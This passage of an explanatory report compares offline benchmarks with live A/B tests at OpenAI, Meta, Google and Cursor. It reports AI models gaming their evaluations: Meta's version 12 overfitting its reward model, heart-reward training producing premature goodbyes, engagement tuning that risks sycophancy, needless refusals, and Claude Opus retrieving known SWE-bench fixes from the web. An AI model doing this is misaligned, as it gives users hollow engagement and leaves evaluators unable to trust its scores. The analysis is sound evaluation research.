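Offline and live results also conflicted for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its responses were acceptable, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the previous default model. In live experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model and said it would continue monitoring and investigate why the results differed.

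OpenAI had better reason to trust the live result this time, because it was looking for bad responses as well as satisfied users. It had also made the simulated conversations deliberately difficult, so their failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But bad responses about self-harm are rare in everyday traffic, and a live experiment could easily be too small to detect an increase. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the experiment or the number of bad responses it found.

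## Meta's AI characters: fifteen model versions tuned for engagement

Meta's AI characters are social chatbots, not assistants that answer questions. People create, share and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. OpenAI treated return visits as one of several signs that an update was good, while Meta made engagement the main goal of its characters' training and ran A/B tests to see whether each new version achieved it.

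*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model that Meta finished between March 2024 and March 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Engagement rose with most of the later versions, but Nie and colleagues did not measure whether chatting more made people better off.

### The training cycle

Meta learned how engaging a model version was only after people had used it for days, and the result didn't show which replies to change. Meta therefore needed reward models, which can score a single reply during training.

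Each cycle started with recent conversations from users and internal testers. Meta removed private and unsafe material and near-duplicates, and capped each character's share of the sample at 3% so that a few popular ones would not dominate. Annotators then compared two possible replies at the same point in a conversation and chose the more engaging one. Some read existing conversations, while others chatted with a character and made a choice at every turn. Annotators also marked needless refusals and replies that broke character.

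Meta trained reward models on these choices, using the same Bradley-Terry formula that Arena uses to rank chatbots. Candidate models then answered real prompts, and Meta trained the chat model on the replies with the highest reward-model scores. Finally, Meta rewarded the chat model's own high-scoring replies, much as RedNote did. If the new version passed Meta's offline tests, Meta sent it about 10% of traffic for seven days and kept another 10% on the current version for comparison.

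### Breadth and depth

Meta's two main metrics are engagement breadth, which is how regularly people use the characters, and engagement depth, which is how much the people who use them do. For a group of n users:

breadth = (1/n) Σ Ȳᵢ

depth = Σ Sᵢ / (number of users with Sᵢ > 0)

Ȳᵢ is the share of periods in the test, such as days, in which user i engaged with a character. Sᵢ is that user's total engagement over the week, such as the number of messages sent. Meta reports the lift, which is 100 × (new version's value / old version's value − 1).

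Suppose four people have the old version for a week. One chats on all seven days and sends 70 messages, one chats on two days and sends 10, one chats on one day and sends 4, and one never chats. Breadth is (7 + 2 + 1 + 0)/28, or 36%, and depth is 84/3, or 28 messages. If a new version leads the person who sent 4 messages to stop chatting and changes nothing else, breadth falls to 9/28, or 32%, but depth rises 43% to 80/2, or 40 messages, even though nobody chatted more.

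This can happen because depth leaves out everyone who didn't use the characters. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the new version can affect who uses the characters, so the two averages may cover different kinds of people. Dividing total messages by the number of people in the group would avoid the problem. In the example, messages per person fall from 21 to 20.

Reporting breadth alongside depth helps show whether a depth gain comes from losing users, because breadth falls when people give up. Lost users could account for all of Meta's largest depth gain, 19.4%, only if at least 16% of the people who would have used the old version stayed away from the new one. Breadth rose by 2.1% in that test, so lost users probably explain little of the gain.

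### Results of the live tests

The last two columns of the table show how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the previous version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on user prompts | Preferred on internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
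| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues' figures show that breadth and depth each rose in seven of the eight versions. Both rose in only six, not seven as they report, because breadth fell slightly with version 8 and depth fell with version 12. Both gains were statistically significant in versions 10, 11, 13 and 14. This is still a strong record compared with Bing, where only about 15% of ideas succeeded, although the two rates aren't directly comparable because each of Meta's versions combined many changes.

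Some of the gains came from new features. Version 9 let users ask a character for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version and accounts for nearly all of version 9's gain. In version 10, characters began sending pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for its higher engagement.

### The cost on benchmarks

Version 7, the last before launch, scored lower than its Llama base on every standard benchmark Nie and colleagues compared. They also published most of the scores for version 14.

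| Benchmark | Llama base | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |

Between versions 7 and 14, most of these scores partly or fully recovered even as engagement rose, though programming scores fell. The recovery may have happened because Meta kept mixing Llama's own training data into each version.

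The scores were also a poor guide to how much people liked the model as a character. GPT-4o scored 76.6% on MATH, 26 points more than version 7, but annotators who compared the two in conversation preferred version 7's replies 46.2% of the time. Few people will miss programming skills in a fictional character, but a general assistant tuned the same way could lose abilities its users need, and a week of engagement data might not reveal the loss.

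### Version 12 and overfitting to the reward model

Version 12 looked like the best version yet on user prompts, where the reward model rated its reply above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. On the internal testers' prompts, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 5.6%) and breadth barely changed.

Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had overfitted to the reward model. It had learned to write replies that the reward model scored highly, whether or not people enjoyed them. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons made by annotators. As training pushes the chat model towards higher scores, its replies become less like those the annotators judged, and the scores become less reliable.

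Meta's reward models had trouble with new data even without this pressure. On annotators' live chats from after their training data ended, they agreed with the annotators only 50% to 55% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement on a new batch rose to between 63% and 67% after Meta added it to the training data. The chat model also benefited from newer prompts. In one A/B test, training it on prompts from the latest version's conversations produced 10.6% more depth than training it on older ones.

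A second reward model, which compared the two replies directly instead of scoring each separately, missed the problem and preferred version 12 on 66.8% of user prompts. Only the results on the internal prompts gave a clear warning. Both reward models were trained on the same annotators' choices, so they may have missed the same flaws.

Meta then decided that a new version's win rate under the reward model should be below 65%, and ideally about 60%. It also treats a large gap between the win rates on user prompts and internal prompts as a sign of overfitting.

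The published figures offer little support for the 65% ceiling. Version 11 exceeded it and raised depth by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the ceiling, but version 14, which came after Meta adopted it, reached 68.1% on user prompts. Version 14 also had the largest gain in breadth. The internal prompts look more useful. Versions 8 and 12 were the only two to score below 50% on them, and the only two without a significant gain in either metric. Eight versions are too few to establish a rule, but checking a second set of prompts takes little effort compared with a failed live test.

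### Emojis, length and stock phrases

Meta also monitors superficial habits that a reward model might favour. It checks whether the replies annotators chose are longer than those they rejected, or contain more emojis or stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown". It repeats these measurements after each stage of training. Meta reduced repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60% by filtering them out of the training data.

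Emojis were harder to control. In one experiment, Meta removed them from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise a reply's score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Meta now cleans those messages as well.

Nie and colleagues link version 12's failure partly to too many emojis. Their detailed figures don't clearly support this, since 16.7% of version 12's replies contained an emoji, compared with 20.2% for the more successful version 10.

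Meta also considered rewarding the chat model directly for users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. It decided against this partly because people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or saying good night. A model trained on those reactions could learn sycophancy. Meta used the two signals only to help select training examples.

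### Training on "love" reactions

An earlier Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), did reward such reactions. It used the heart emoji that people can add to a reply from Meta AI, the company's general assistant. About one reply in 1,000 got a heart.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these "love" reactions, then used it offline to score ten earlier versions of the assistant. The average scores closely matched the changes in "love" reactions that live A/B tests had measured, with a correlation of 0.95.

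Next, they trained three new versions. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3, but the weight of the love reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
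| Offline helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% rise means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Training on hearts also rewarded saying goodbye. People tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. In one example, the user had only said hello, and the assistant replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day.

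The reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone. They recommend using it alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to stay. New users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who already enjoy chatting may both give more hearts and return, so this doesn't show that more hearts will bring people back. Even if the link were causal, and the rate means the share of replies with a heart, a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% would increase those odds by only about 0.02%.

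Training for hearts can also conflict with training for engagement, because a model gets more hearts when it ends conversations but more depth when it prolongs them. Neither metric measures whether the person got what they wanted from the chat.

### Meta's case for engagement

Mark Zuckerberg defended the idea that use reflects value when he testified in February 2026 in a trial about Instagram, which did not concern the AI characters. According to Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids' Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026), he said that Meta had moved away from goals for time spent to focus on usefulness, and that he believed "if something is valuable, people will use it more." Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* reports that he called time spent a "proxy" for value. The opposing lawyer had shown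 jurors internal milestones in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026.

Zuckerberg begins his argument for AI characters with loneliness. In a podcast excerpt published by FlowingData (2025), he said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants more connection. He thought AI would probably not replace in-person connections.

Engagement is easier to defend as a measure for these characters than for a search engine. People who chat for fun get at least part of the benefit while they are chatting, so a longer conversation may be a better one. Returning to chat also takes more time than voting, and there is no answer key for scoring a conversation. Meta's models also improved in ways users probably wanted. The share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and the rate of needless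 refusals on user prompts fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15.

### Does A/B testing select models that retain people without helping them?

The objection is that a company using A/B tests on engagement will keep any change that brings people back. Better replies can do this, but so can flattery or attempts to stop users from ending a conversation. If the company repeats the test with every update, these changes will accumulate whether or not they help users.

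The tests alone exert little pressure of this kind, because eight yes-or-no decisions about whole versions can't shape a model in much detail. Meta's reward model has far more influence. It scores individual replies throughout training, and Meta trained it on the choices of annotators who picked the more engaging reply. Changing the A/B metric while keeping this training target would remove only a small part of the problem.

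Meta's results can't show how much of the extra engagement came from better conversations, because a stronger habit could produce the same figures. A randomised trial offers better evidence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) modified Llama 3.1 70B, the base model for Meta's characters, to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to chat with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

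In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. They did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Those who used them were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points.

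After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations, so a large average benefit or harm over the month is unlikely.

These results support the objection's main premise, that a chatbot can make people want more of it without measurably benefiting them. They don't show that the average person was worse off. Participants had agreed to daily sessions, so the trial measured what they said they would do later, not whether they came back unprompted.

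People preferred a moderately relationship-seeking version to the most extreme one, and the moderate version also produced the strongest attachment. A company that selected for engagement might therefore end up with a chatbot that seems reasonable in any single conversation, and reviewers who read a few transcripts would find little to object to.

### What a seven-day test cannot show

A seven-day test would end before most of this initial appeal faded, as it would with any other novelty effect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the gap in how engaging people found the two kinds of chatbot shrank by about 0.36 points per session, and after five weekday sessions it would still have been between 9 and 10 points.

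Effects on the rest of someone's life may take longer still to appear. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, a similar service from another company, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at first were more likely to still be using it. But heavier use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with other people in person and with slightly lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for earlier well-being.

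This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. As in the month-long ChatGPT study, loneliness may explain the heavier use. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show which change came first. Heavy users were also less likely to answer that survey.

Seven-day tests also don't show whether gains accumulate. If every change in breadth had lasted, the eight versions together would have raised it by about 21%. Nie and colleagues show total engagement growing over this period, but acknowledge that model updates were not the only cause. Meta could measure the combined effect by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on an old version for several months, but Nie and colleagues report no such comparison.

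Meta could ask the same groups about their well-being. By the sample-size formula in the Bing section, a survey of about 6,400 people per group could detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. A survey of that size is feasible for a product with millions of users. It would have to include people who had stopped using the characters, or it would have the same flaw as the depth metric.

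## Google's AI Overviews: company claims about user satisfaction

Meta published the size of its engagement gains, which let readers check some of its conclusions. Google has published much less about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many of its search results pages. It says that people who get these summaries search more and are more satisfied, but its main statements give no figures for satisfaction.

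Liz Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, made the best-known claim on 6 August in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. She wrote that, according to Google's data, "people are happier with the experience and are searching more than ever." She did not explain how Google had measured happiness or which users it had compared.

Google had already made this claim in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (March 2025), which describes people who use AI Overviews as "more satisfied with their results." The same words appear in Google's *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, a draft that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against the company. A legal reviewer approved the draft on 13 June, apparently in 2024, a few weeks after AI Overviews launched. Staff had adapted most of it from previously approved statements and an explainer about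 the trial version, which people had to sign up for. The satisfaction claim may therefore have originally described volunteers, who probably liked AI answers more than the average user did.

In July 2025, Google reported that AI Overviews were driving over 10% more queries, according to MediaPost's *Google Hits Back At Pew Report*, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's AI features "cause users to search more." Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reported that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026. It also reported one billion for AI Mode, a separate conversational version of Search, and added that "people love it."

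### How Google tests changes to Search

Google has the means to measure all this properly. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes three kinds of test, with counts for 2023.

| Test | What happens | Number in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Search quality test | Paid raters judge how well results meet a request | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side comparison | Raters see results with and without a change and say which they prefer | 124,942 |
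| Live experiment | Some users get the change, and Google compares them with a control group | 16,871 |

Only about one test in 50 was live, though a live experiment involves far more people than a rating task. Google usually starts a live experiment with 0.1% of people and looks at what they click on, how many queries they make, how many they abandon and how long they take to click. It launched 4,781 changes that year. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* reported on a leaked list of over 800 experiments active in June 2025.

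Google says it tested AI Overviews with raters, side-by-side comparisons and the volunteer trial, and had testers try to provoke bad answers. It has not cited results from any of these tests to support its satisfaction claim.

### The criticism that every claim leads back to Google

In late May 2026, Carl Hendy, a search consultant, looked for the source of each public claim that users prefer AI search. According to PPC Land, Hendy wrote on LinkedIn that they all came from Google. The only outside research Hendy found was a survey of about 21,000 adults in 21 countries, which Google had commissioned from the polling company Ipsos. Two thirds of respondents had used an AI tool in the past year, but Ipsos didn't ask whether they preferred AI answers to ordinary search results. Only 16% trusted AI tools "a great deal" to give accurate information, ranging from 3% in the United States to 49%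 in Nigeria.

Hendy's clients want visitors from search engines, so he has a reason to dislike AI Overviews. But Google could easily answer the criticism by publishing how it measured satisfaction, which groups it compared and for how long, and how large the difference was.

Search Engine Journal's *The Data Behind Google’s AI Overviews* quotes Pichai as once reporting "an increase in search usage among people who use the new AI overviews." The comparison group matters most here, because people who search a lot are also more likely to come across an AI Overview. Suppose half of all users search once a week, the other half search 20 times, and 42% of searches produce an AI Overview at random. Nearly all the heavy users will see at least one, but only 42% of the light users will. Those who saw one will average about 14 searches and those who didn't will average one, even if AI Overviews have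 no effect on anybody. Google may have avoided this mistake by using a randomised control group, but its public wording doesn't make clear whether it did.

The size of the difference matters because Google has enough users to detect tiny ones. With 0.1% of 2.5 billion users, or 2.5 million people, the sample-size formula in the Bing section gives a detectable difference of 4/√2,500,000, or about 0.0025 standard deviations. On a five-point satisfaction scale, that would be a few thousandths of a point. The claim that "people are happier" could therefore be statistically sound even if the change were too small for any user to notice.

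To assess Google's claim that users are "happier", an outsider would also need to know how it was measured, because it could be based on a survey or on behaviour. Hwang and colleagues explain that neither a click nor the lack of one shows that a search succeeded. More searching is also ambiguous, since Baidu counted fewer changed queries as an improvement, while Google presents more queries as one.

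Nobody outside Google can check its claims against the test data, but companies can give outsiders that access. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment that the Washington Post ran on its own site search in autumn 2024, in which 10,922 of 37,561 readers got an AI answer above the usual results. Because the researchers had access to the data, they found that the two groups had differed slightly before their first search, and could check whether adjusting for this changed the findings.

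In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority required Google to give publishers more control over how its AI features use their content. According to the law firm Steptoe, Google must also provide detailed metrics on how users engage with that content. Publishers should then learn more about clicks, but the metrics won't necessarily show whether searchers were satisfied.

### Usage when a feature is the default

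The 2.5 billion monthly users are weak evidence that people want AI Overviews, since anyone can become one of them by searching. Users can avoid the summaries by adding "-AI" to a query or switching to the "Web" tab, but they have to do this for every search. Common Sense Media (2026), which tested Google's AI search features on children's accounts, reports that no setting lets children and teenagers use Google Search without those features.

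Microsoft has released a browser extension that turns off Bing's AI answers, according to PPC Land. If Google offered a similar switch, the share of people who used it would be better evidence of what users prefer than the number who see AI Overviews. That share would still understate dislike, because many people never change a setting.

AI Mode's billion users are somewhat better evidence, because people usually have to open it. But Google also leads people to AI Mode from AI Overviews. According to Google's help page on AI Overviews, phone users can tap "Show more" on a summary and continue into AI Mode.

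Google also points to longer queries, telling Australian marketers that early testers' queries were two to three times as long as traditional searches. People may be asking questions they couldn't ask before, or they may be adding detail because a short query failed. Google's choice of when to show AI Overviews can also mean that searches with them tend to be longer, even if nobody has changed their habits. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 questions entered into Google with the same questions entered as keywords. The full questions produced an AI Overview 86.2% of the time and the keywords 76.5%.

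Critics of Google can point to growth at DuckDuckGo, a search engine that lets people turn AI off. DuckDuckGo reported that its US app installations rose by an average of 18.1% in the week after Google announced a larger role for AI in Search in May 2026. The analytics firm Apptopia separately estimated a 29% rise in daily US downloads. Installing a rival app shows that people made a choice, which the 2.5 billion figure does not. But they may have installed it out of curiosity after reading the news, and may never have used it again. DuckDuckGo's highest figure, 30.5%, compared 25 May, a US public holiday, with an ordinary Monday. DuckDuckGo also started from a small base, with about 0.9% of the world's searches in late 2024.

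### Click studies

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) covers a month of browsing by 900 people in spring 2025, including 68,879 distinct Google queries. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after seeing an AI Overview.

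The Pew Research Center published these figures in July 2025, and PPC Land reports that Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset." Part of that objection is reasonable, because Google decides which searches get an AI Overview, and someone who types a question with a short answer might not have clicked anyway. The researchers also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after people had made their searches, so some pages may have changed.

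Reid wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year and that outside reports of dramatic declines were inaccurate. The total can stay stable while each search brings fewer clicks, as long as people search more, so websites can still get fewer visitors than they otherwise would have.

### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided comparing unlike searches by hiding AI Overviews from randomly chosen people. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States, who installed an extension in their desktop Chrome browser for two weeks. Google worked as usual for 396 people. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 got AI Mode for all their searches. Before the analysis,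 the researchers excluded 19 people who were found to work as search raters for Google.

The first two rows of the table come from the June revision and cover only searches that triggered an AI Overview or would have triggered one. The other rows come from the April draft and cover all searches.

| | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding ads | 0.37 | 0.62 |
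| Searches without such a click | 73% | 54% |
| Searches per person in two weeks | 98 | 93 |
| Satisfaction, quality and ease of finding information (1 to 5) | 4.0 to 4.1 | 4.0 to 4.1 |

In their revised results, Agarwal and Sen estimate that an AI Overview reduces clicks to outside websites by 39.8%. When a search didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, so the Overviews almost certainly caused the difference. The effect came from summaries at the very top of the page.

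This is strong evidence that websites lose visitors, but we can infer little from it about whether users lost anything, because someone who doesn't click may have found the answer on the results page (a "good abandonment"). AI Overviews are also only one reason people don't click. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis in which up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, half of all searches ended without an outside click even when AI Overviews were hidden.

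The survey results are the closest independent test of Google's satisfaction claim, and they don't support it. People without AI Overviews were just as satisfied with Google, and over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure. A large improvement is unlikely, but the survey could easily have missed a small one. About 320 people per group answered it, so if ratings varied by about one point from person to person, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 points or more. They also asked about Google as a whole, although AI Overviews appeared in only about 41% of searches.

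The evidence on how much people search is weaker still. Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews don't change the number of searches people make, but their estimate is too imprecise to show this. People with AI Overviews made five more searches on average, and the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 12 fewer to 22 more. The 10% increase Google reports would be about nine more searches, well within that range. The researchers' registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, was for about 1,500 participants, and even that many would have left a wide interval.

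Google's claim about "quality clicks" has less support. Reid defined these as clicks after which the user doesn't quickly return to the results. If AI Overviews mainly removed poor clicks, the extra clicks in the group without AI Overviews should have been worse on average. But the June revision found no meaningful difference in how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds, or how long they stayed.

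People in the AI Mode group rated Google much lower, at 2.9 to 3.2 on the same three questions. Many had dropped out or found ways around the extension, so those who answered probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left. The ratings suggest that making AI Mode the default would annoy many users. They don't show that people who choose AI Mode dislike it, because participants had to use it for every search, even when they just wanted to reach a particular website.

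Participants in all three groups used desktop computers and were willing to install tracking software for money. Two weeks may also be too short for people to miss a feature they had grown used to. Google could run the same test on phones, for months, with thousands of times as many people.

### Sources and accuracy

User satisfaction would not show that the summaries are accurate. Google says it measures factual accuracy and reported "major gains" in March 2025, again without figures. On its help page, Google warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes."

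Outside researchers can study the content of AI Overviews without Google's data. On 7 and 8 December 2025, Grossman and colleagues collected ordinary Google results, AI Overviews and answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash for 11,500 queries. AI Overviews appeared for 51.5% of the 5,000 queries that best represented real searches. On average, only 18% of the sources used by either an AI Overview or the ordinary results below it appeared in both. With about nine sources each, that is roughly three in common. AI Overviews also changed their sources more than ordinary search did when the researchers ran the same query twice.

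AI Overviews appeared for 93.8% of political queries, and Grossman and colleagues found that AI search relied on less credible sources for high-stakes questions. A third of the AI Overviews they checked for a stance took one, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. They compared sources but did not measure how many answers were correct, so their results can't provide an error rate.

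## Cursor: checking an in-house benchmark against live use

Unlike a search summary, code can be run to see whether it works. Cursor, a coding assistant that offers models from many companies, takes advantage of this. It scores models on a benchmark made from its own engineers' work, runs A/B tests on its customers, and uses the live results to check the benchmark.

A Cursor user describes a task, and a model working as an agent reads files, runs commands and edits the code. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools. Cursor tests both the models and changes to the harness.

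### Why Cursor distrusted public benchmarks

Cursor's evaluation team noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on one of its own models, explains the mismatch. SWE-bench, a widely used family of benchmarks made from past bugs in public software, mostly tests isolated bug fixes and describes them in unusual detail. Models may have seen the fixes in training. The tests check only whether the code works, but developers also care about readability, speed and cost. On one version of SWE-bench, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3%, almost level with GPT-5 at 74.9%.

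Newer models can also look up the answers during the test. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026), Naman Jain of Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web, instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the projects' histories and blocked most internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

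On another version, SWE-bench Multilingual, the restrictions moved Composer 2.5 from about 3 points ahead of the older Opus 4.6 to more than 4 points behind it. Blocking the internet also stops a model from reading documentation that a programmer could fairly consult, so leaked fixes may not explain the whole drop.

### How Cursor builds CursorBench

Cursor builds CursorBench tasks from requests its own engineers made to AI agents. Cursor explains on its forum that its Cursor Blame tool labels each line of code as written by a person, autocomplete or an agent running a particular model, and links it to the conversation behind it. Cursor can therefore trace the code its engineers committed (saved to the project's history) back to the original request, and it uses that code as a reference solution. Another AI agent grades the attempts and can accept different correct solutions, according to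 *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark. Cursor refreshes the tasks every two to three months.

The in-house benchmark's prompts are short and vague, like ordinary requests to an agent. The median prompt has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on public benchmarks. But the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench.

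In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The engineer attaches part of the code and asks the agent to check the server logs. The code looks correct, and the logs contain warnings about unrelated services. To solve the task, a model has to find a bug in a tool the engineer didn't mention, which translates the code into an older form of JavaScript. The bug makes the program keep the error from the first attempt and raise it again at the end.

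This way of collecting tasks has its own biases. The people who build Cursor probably use it more skilfully than most customers. A request that never led to committed code provides no reference solution, so the benchmark may leave out some of the most frustrating sessions. And if an agent wrote the committed code, the reference solution may favour that agent's way of solving problems, even with a flexible grader.

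### The current scores

On 1 December 2026, Cursor's evaluation page listed 53 combinations of model and effort setting for CursorBench 4.1. The effort setting controls how much work a model puts into a task. The table shows a selection.

| Model and effort setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 |
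| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 54.5% | $3.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, max | 54.4% | $8.63 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 |

Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful, but gives no margins of error. The costs may be more useful to a buyer than the exact ranks. Opus 5.5 at its high setting did as well as Sonnet 5.5 at its maximum for less than half the price.

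Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. Fable 5 reached 72.9% on an earlier version, a record at the time, while its successor Fable 5.1 scored 51.8% on version 4.0, which had added longer jobs. Even the small revision from 4.0 to 4.1, which changed some tasks and gave agents more time, affected the ranking. On version 4.0, Sonnet 5.5 at its maximum setting led Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting, 55.5% to 52.9%. On version 4.1, Argon led, 56.5% to 54.4%. Replacing tasks keeps the benchmark close to current work, but it makes progress hard to follow unless Cursor also reruns older models.

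### The live half

Cursor also runs A/B tests of different versions of the harness. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz, April 2026) lists simple measures, such as speed and the number of tool calls, and two that come closer to measuring quality.

Keep Rate is the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's project after a fixed time. If an agent writes 200 lines and 150 of them are still there a week later, the Keep Rate at one week is 75%. The other measure uses a language model to judge from the user's next messages whether the user was satisfied. It treats moving on to the next feature as a sign of satisfaction and pasting in an error message as a sign of dissatisfaction.

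Each measure can catch some of the other's mistakes. If a developer gives up on the agent and rewrites the code by hand, they may seem from their messages to have moved on happily, but Keep Rate will fall. Keep Rate may also fall because a developer changed their mind about a feature and deleted good code, even though their messages contain no complaint.

Cursor has used these tests to reject changes that looked promising. For example, it tried a more expensive model for summarising long conversations, but dropped the idea after finding that it made a negligible difference to quality.

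In July 2026 Cursor relied on live tests for Cursor Router, a feature that picks a model for each request. It considered offline tests too small and too far from real use for this purpose. The offline tests also left out the cost of switching models during a conversation. AI providers store the part of a conversation that a model has already processed, but a different model has to process that part again, which costs money.

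### Turning a disagreement into a new test

Cursor's post *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (11 March 2026) presents the company's offline and live tests as a single process. Cursor uses the live experiments to find cases where automated scores and developers' satisfaction differ, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents*.

Suppose a new model scores higher on CursorBench, but more users correct it in the A/B test. Engineers read some of those conversations and find that the model edits files when users only asked a question. They collect similar requests and write a grading rule that penalises unwanted edits. They then test every later model on these requests to catch the same problem before release.

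The sequence is invented, but Cursor does have an offline test for unwanted edits, along with others for ambiguous prompts, instruction following, code quality and interruptions. To make one, the team identifies an important kind of behaviour, selects examples that bring it out and writes a grading guide. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* doesn't link any of these tests to a particular live result, so outsiders can't tell how often a disagreement between live results and the benchmark has led to a new test.

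OpenAI's checks before the sycophantic ChatGPT update did not include a test of this kind. A live test can reveal a fault, but a company needs an offline test to check every later version for that fault at low cost.

### Where offline and live results part

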